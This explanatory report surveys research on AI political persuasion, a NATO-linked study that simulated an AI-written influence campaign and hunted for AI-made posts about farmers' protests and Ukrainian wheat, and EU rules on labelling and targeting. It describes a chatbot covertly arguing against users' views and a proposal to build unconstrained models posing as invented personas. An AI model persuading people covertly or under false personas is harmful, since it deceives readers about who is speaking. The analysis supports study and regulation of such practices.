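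The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), isolated how much personal data adds to persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. Some models were given the person's opinion and the reasons for it, while others were trained on this information plus demographic details, or used it to choose their replies. On average, personalisation added 0.43 percentage points to the persuasive effect, and no method added more than one point. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence added 2.29 points compared with telling it to be as persuasive as possible.

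During a conversation, a model can use a person's replies to adapt to them, so the 0.43 points measure only the value of having data beforehand, not the value of adapting at all. This matters less for the Centre's simulation, which produced posts that cannot adapt to a reply. In the study that reported the 0.43-point result, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

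These experiments test tailoring a message to a person, which is only half of precision persuasion. They provide little evidence about the other half, choosing whom to approach. A campaign that uses personal data to find undecided or easily discouraged people could benefit even if it sends them all the same text. The Centre did not test this either, and it chose committed opponents, who would seem to be a difficult audience.

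### Persuasion without personal data

AI can be very persuasive without a profile of the person it is talking to. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with elite debaters and professional canvassers in 18,978 conversations. The models moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, so opponents are easier to persuade than they seem.

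The models probably outperformed the debaters because they made more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human speed and length, they made about 12 and did no better than the debaters. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that newer models also outperformed campaign advertisements. Claude models, the family that includes the model that refused in 2024, were the most persuasive, and Grok was the least.

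When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that the effect also depends on people paying attention. They gave some of their 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, the chatbot moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21.

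A covert social media campaign is closer to the quiet chatbot than to the open debate, because it reaches people who came to do something else and can scroll past. This may partly explain why the large effects found in experiments have not shown up in the real world, as *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues. For the Centre's scenario, the evidence suggests that collecting and analysing 680,000 posts would improve a message only slightly, and that getting people to read it properly would be the harder problem.

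### The same method in NATO's hands

Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues wrote their January 2024 report partly for the people who plan NATO's psychological operations, and recommended COM-B to them for analysing audiences. To show how AI could help, they invented a campaign to precede a military exercise in Latvia, aimed at two imaginary groups: young Russian-speaking sports fans in large EU cities, and middle-aged Latvian-speaking men near the borders with Russia and Belarus. GPT-4 predicted how each group would react to the exercise and suggested slogans and pictures. The researchers found the results generic, but they expected further experiments to produce an AI toolkit "designed for precise micro-targeting".

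Haiduchyk and colleagues had just tested these methods as an adversary might use them. In August, they likewise wrote that more advanced versions could benefit military and government communicators by targeting specific groups more precisely. They added that NATO remained committed to its own policies and to the responsible use of AI.

There is a reasonable case for this. Armed forces have to explain themselves to people who distrust them, and a communicator who understands that distrust is less likely to make it worse. In the imaginary campaign, GPT-4's output included a warning that a show of force would confirm what both groups already believed about NATO. According to the January report, NATO's psychological operations use true information attributable to the Alliance or its partners. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons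 they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Truthful messages from a named sender can be persuasion in this sense.

The main objection is that the method requires a military body to sort people by their political opinions without asking them. Both imaginary groups live in the EU, mostly in countries that NATO exists to defend, and real people like them may well resent being profiled. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked people in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about an issue they cared about. People judged outreach more harshly both when it aimed to persuade and when it came from an AI. If personal data adds less than half a point to a message's effect, this kind of profiling offers NATO little benefit and risks serious damage to the public trust it depends on.

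The Centre's researchers have since moved further from the safeguard of a named, truthful sender. Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia end their 2026 study by calling on Western governments to develop offensive capabilities as well as defences. These would include controlled programmes to build models without safety constraints that could adopt "culturally attuned personas" in an adversary's information space. They argue that relying on defence alone gives the initiative to opponents who use these tools freely. But a reader who takes an invented persona for a real person does not know that a government is speaking, so cannot judge the message by its source.

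## AI-made campaigns on social media and the rules proposed against them

Before simulating a campaign, Haiduchyk and colleagues looked for real ones in public posts about the farmers' protests and imports of Ukrainian grain. They ran the posts through software that estimates whether a text or picture was made by AI. They found several sets of accounts acting together, but the software was too unreliable to show how common AI-made content was. The European Union now requires some of the measures they recommended, although the rules are easier to apply to political parties than to anonymous accounts.

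### Counting AI-made posts

The posts date from 1 January to 25 March 2024 and contain German or Russian keywords such as "Bauernprotest" (farmers' protest). The researchers found adverts in Facebook's and TikTok's public ad libraries. VKontakte has no such library, and X's library can be searched only by advertiser, so they looked for posts labelled as advertising on those two networks and found none.

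| Material | Collected | Flagged as AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook posts | 25,094 | 548 |
| VKontakte posts | 25,403 | 478 |
| X posts | 11,060 | 58 |
| TikTok videos | 3,363 | 11 |
| Facebook adverts | 373 | 14 |
| TikTok adverts | 446 | 8 |

These figures do not give the share of AI-made content, partly because the researchers could not check everything. The text detector needed at least 25 words to make a reasonable guess, which ruled out many posts on X. On TikTok they could not check the pictures in ordinary posts or the text of adverts.

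Detectors look for statistical patterns that distinguish machine-made content from human work. To choose one for text, the researchers tested three tools on 20 German and 20 Russian samples. AI models had written half the samples in each language, and people had written the rest. Hive Moderation labelled all 40 as human, missing every AI text. The best tool, Scribbr, caught 17 of the 20 AI texts and wrongly flagged one of the 20 human ones. Hive did much better on pictures, with one mistake in 50.

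A false-alarm rate of one in 20 matters a great deal when people wrote most of the posts. Suppose people wrote 15,000 Facebook posts, close to the number the researchers were able to check. A detector that wrongly flags one human text in 20 would produce 750 false alarms, more than all the Facebook posts they flagged. This example is simplified, since some of the flags came from the image detector. The true rate on Facebook must also have been lower than one in 20, or there would have been more flags, but a test on 20 human texts is too small to determine how much lower. By the usual statistical standard, one error in 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between 0.13% and 25%. At 0.13%, the 15,000 posts would produce only about 20 false alarms.

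The detector probably missed a lot of AI text as well. In a further test on 450 GPT-4o texts, those of about 25 words or more scored an average of 68.4%, barely above the researchers' 65% cut-off for flagging a post. The researchers had also chosen that cut-off using their test samples, which were written as news and may not resemble social media posts. The true number of AI-made posts could therefore be well above or well below the number flagged.

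The same problem affects a comparison between the two languages. About three-quarters of the flagged German content was pictures, whereas the flagged Russian content was split more evenly between pictures and text. People may have used AI differently in the two languages, but Scribbr might also have flagged more Russian text even if both had contained the same amount of AI text. It missed three of the ten German AI texts and none of the Russian ones, and its only false alarm was in Russian.

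### Who was posting

The clearest case of coordination concerned Ukrainian wheat. The detector flagged 23 Facebook posts with identical text, which said it was "confirmed" that the wheat was full of toxins and pesticides. The researchers then searched for similar wording and found another 211 posts across Facebook, VKontakte and X. The message also appeared in French, Dutch and Romanian, and some accounts posted it within the same minute. It described Slovakia's April 2023 ban on sales of Ukrainian wheat, which followed tests on only one delivery to a mill. Some of the posts linked to a genuine article from May 2023, but they appeared in March 2024.

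This is good evidence of coordination but weak evidence of AI. Because the 23 posts were identical, the detector in effect tested only one text, and a single mistake would have produced all 23 flags. Haiduchyk and colleagues suggest that some of the other posts scored lower because people edited them after a machine had written them, but posts written entirely by people would also score low. The repetition and timing would have exposed the campaign without any AI detector. The campaign also made little use of what the researchers consider AI's main advantage to a manipulator, producing unique content for many accounts at almost no cost.

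Another set of duplicate posts supported the farmers, attacked Germany's governing coalition and mentioned auf1.tv, an Austrian far-right website known for conspiracy theories. Two accounts published the same text six seconds apart. These accounts also spread Covid conspiracy theories and links to Russia Today, which the Kremlin controls.

The TikTok page Nachrichten Deutschland (News Germany) published news videos that were probably AI-made, with cut-out photographs of politicians and a voice that always had the same tone. The researchers compare it to a network of 300 pro-Kremlin channels that another investigation had exposed, but the similarity between the videos does not show that the same people made them. A second TikTok account, promoted with paid ads, carried deepfakes (realistic fake videos) of German politicians.

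The far-right Alternative for Germany (AfD) used AI-made pictures in Facebook adverts that supported the farmers and criticised the government's green policies, but people appear to have written the text. BVB/Freie Wähler, a political group in Brandenburg, paid to promote a post whose text and picture both scored above 99%. The post described the photo as "digitally created" but did not mention the text. Both parties campaigned under their own names for positions they openly held, which is ordinary politics with or without AI. The accounts in the wheat campaign, by contrast, gave the false impression that many separate people were worried about pesticides, and would have done so even if a person had written every word.

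Haiduchyk and colleagues write that the wheat, auf1.tv and TikTok cases "may have been part of hostile communications", and they do not name an organiser. They are more confident about who was responsible for CopyCop, a network of fake news outlets that used AI, but they rely on the security company Recorded Future, which linked the network to Russia.

The researchers also provide no evidence of whom any of these campaigns targeted. They might have been able to find out for the adverts, because the EU's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to publish the main criteria advertisers used to choose an audience. The researchers used the Facebook and TikTok ad libraries but report no such criteria.

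A campaign can also buy engagement to look popular. In a 2019 test, the Centre's researchers paid €300 for about 54,000 fake likes, comments, views and followers on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and YouTube. Four weeks later, roughly four-fifths were still online. The platforms have changed a lot since then, so the result is a poor guide to what they remove today.

Hybrid CoE, a separate centre that studies threats short of open war, examines in *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation* (2026) how China and Russia have built AI into their information operations. It urges democracies to combine new technology with conventional countermeasures. The wheat campaign supports this advice, since the most useful clues were the posts' timing and repeated wording.

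### What the Centre wanted platforms to do

Haiduchyk and colleagues want platforms to adopt clear policies on AI-made content, suited to the kind of content each carries. On TikTok the AI-made part was usually the video itself, while on Facebook, X and VKontakte AI pictures mostly illustrated human-written text. The researchers consider AI-made text a greater risk on platforms with less video, because the average user finds it harder to recognise than a picture. They welcome TikTok's decision to label AI-made content and to ask users to report anything unlabelled, but think the system needs improvement. They also recommend regular audits to find such content and rules requiring AI companies to make their output detectable.

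Labels and audits depend on accurately identifying AI-made content. A platform that relied on a detector like the one in the study would label some human-written posts as AI-made, and readers might assume that any post without a label was written by a human. Detectable output is more promising because the tool marks the content when it creates it, so nobody has to guess later. However, this works only if the developer cooperates and the user doesn't remove the mark.

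All these measures also focus on how a post was made. The worst behaviour the researchers found was using many accounts to simulate a crowd, and platforms could act against that without knowing whether AI was involved. A rule against coordinated fake accounts would cover the wheat campaign but not the AfD's pictures. If the detector was wrong about the wheat text, a rule about AI would cover only the pictures.

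### Open-source systems and military exemptions

The Centre also recommended closer scrutiny of open-weight models, which never refused its requests in the simulated campaign. In their summary, Haiduchyk and colleagues write that the EU's AI Act does not apply to companies that develop open-source AI without making money from it. Their own legal section shows that this is too broad. Article 2 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, exempts systems under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under Article 5 or Article 50. Article 5 bans certain kinds of manipulation and Article 50 requires AI-made content to carry marks or labels, so the rules most relevant to persuasion still apply to open-source systems.

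Enforcing the rules is the harder problem, because someone who downloads a model can alter it, run it at home and post the results under a false name, and a regulator may never learn who did it.

Other exemptions leave larger gaps. The Act does not cover purely personal uses of AI or systems that armed forces use exclusively for military purposes. It also does not bind NATO, because NATO is an international organisation. NATO has its own six principles for the responsible use of AI, including lawfulness, accountability and bias reduction. The Centre's researchers argue that the commitment to lawfulness could give the AI Act some indirect influence on the Alliance. But none of the six specifically concerns persuasion or people's consent to profiling, so they offer little guidance on whether NATO should use the methods in the simulated campaign.

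### Manipulation and elections under the AI Act

The ban in Article 5 has applied since February 2025. Haiduchyk and colleagues describe it as covering manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and impair informed decisions, but they leave out the important requirement of harm. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's telecommunications regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists several conditions that must all be met, including that the system causes harm or is reasonably likely to, and the Act requires that harm to be significant. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban can apply even when nobody intended to manipulate, which makes it somewhat easier to enforce. Still, a regulator would struggle to show that a misleading post about wheat had caused a reader significant harm.

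Article 6 of the EU's AI Act determines which systems are high-risk and must meet stricter requirements. The Centre's researchers write that these include systems that profile individuals, but the article's text, as published by the European Commission, is narrower. Profiling matters only if a system is already on the Act's list of sensitive uses, where it rules out an exemption for low-risk systems. A bicycle shop that used AI to find likely buyers of cargo bikes would not be classed as high-risk.

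The relevant item on the list of high-risk systems covers AI intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output does not directly reach the public. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* lists as high-risk a system that optimises the targeting of political adverts and a chatbot that a party uses to try to win over voters. A tool that drafts slogans for a party to review and send out is not high-risk. The Centre's simulated campaign would probably not have been high-risk either, both because its models only wrote drafts and because it aimed to build sympathy for farmers, not to influence votes.

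In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), the European Partnership for Democracy welcomes the Commission's draft guidelines on these rules but wants to close one of the gaps by counting systems that analyse voters as high-risk when their results feed directly into messages or targeting. This seems sensible, because otherwise a campaign could profile voters with an unregulated tool and use a regulated one only to deliver the messages. The organisation also asks for a clearer rule on general-purpose chatbots. Under the draft, a chatbot with no safeguard against giving voting advice might be high-risk, but how far this extends is unclear. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

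None of these high-risk requirements applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the election rules to 2 December 2027. Most systems on the market by then will have to comply only if their design changes significantly.

### Marks and labels

Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, comes closest to what the Centre asked for. Developers must mark the text, pictures, sound and video their systems produce so that software can recognise them as AI-made. Those whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply. The marks must be robust and reliable only "as far as this is technically feasible" (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 50 AI Act*), so what the rule requires for text that people can easily copy and rewrite is open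 to dispute.

Organisations that use AI have a separate duty to tell people when a picture, recording or video is a deepfake, and a hidden mark is not enough. They must also label AI-made text that informs the public about matters such as politics or health, unless a person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that a spelling check does not count as a review. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

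If the 2024 cases happened today, they might not all need labels. BVB/Freie Wähler could publish the same post without labelling the text, provided someone at the party had properly reviewed it and took responsibility for it. An organisation that made the TikTok deepfakes would have to label them, but a private individual who made them as a hobby would not. The people behind the wheat campaign would have to label their text if they were acting professionally and had not reviewed it, but they were hiding their coordination, so they would be unlikely to label it.

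Marks that developers add to AI-generated text may be more useful against people who would hide their use of AI, since they do not depend on the user's honesty. Platforms could look for these marks automatically, and the European Commission's AI Office now supervises AI systems built into the largest platforms. But unmarked text could come from a person, an altered model or someone who had rewritten a machine's draft.

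### Limits on political adverts

Two other EU laws deal more directly with the choice of audience. One, the Digital Services Act, bans platforms from showing adverts based on profiling that uses sensitive data, such as political opinions, religion or health. It also bans adverts based on profiling children. These rules cover only adverts, so a campaigner can still write an ordinary post for people with particular political views, as the Centre did in its simulation.

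The EU's political advertising regulation, Regulation (EU) 2024/900, has applied in full since October 2025. An advertiser may use personal data to target political adverts online only if it collected the data from the people concerned and they explicitly agreed to its use for political advertising. Profiling based on sensitive data is forbidden even with that consent. A campaign could not lawfully target adverts using a data broker's list, because the campaign did not collect the data from the people on it. Political adverts must also carry a label and show who paid for them.

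Google announced in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political adverts in the EU, and Meta did the same in July 2025. Both blamed the regulation's requirements. A party can therefore no longer buy Facebook adverts like the AfD's from early 2024, but it can still publish the same pictures as ordinary posts and rely on Facebook's recommendation system to distribute them. In its draft guidelines, the Commission does not treat general recommendation systems as high-risk, although it accepts that they can influence political opinions.

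The withdrawal may reduce targeting by parties that obey the rules, but it would not have affected the wheat campaign, because the researchers found that campaign in ordinary posts. Political adverts can also appear on platforms that ban them. TikTok has prohibited them since 2019, but in 2024 the Centre's researchers found paid videos there that promoted the farmers' protests and attacked Germany's green policies.
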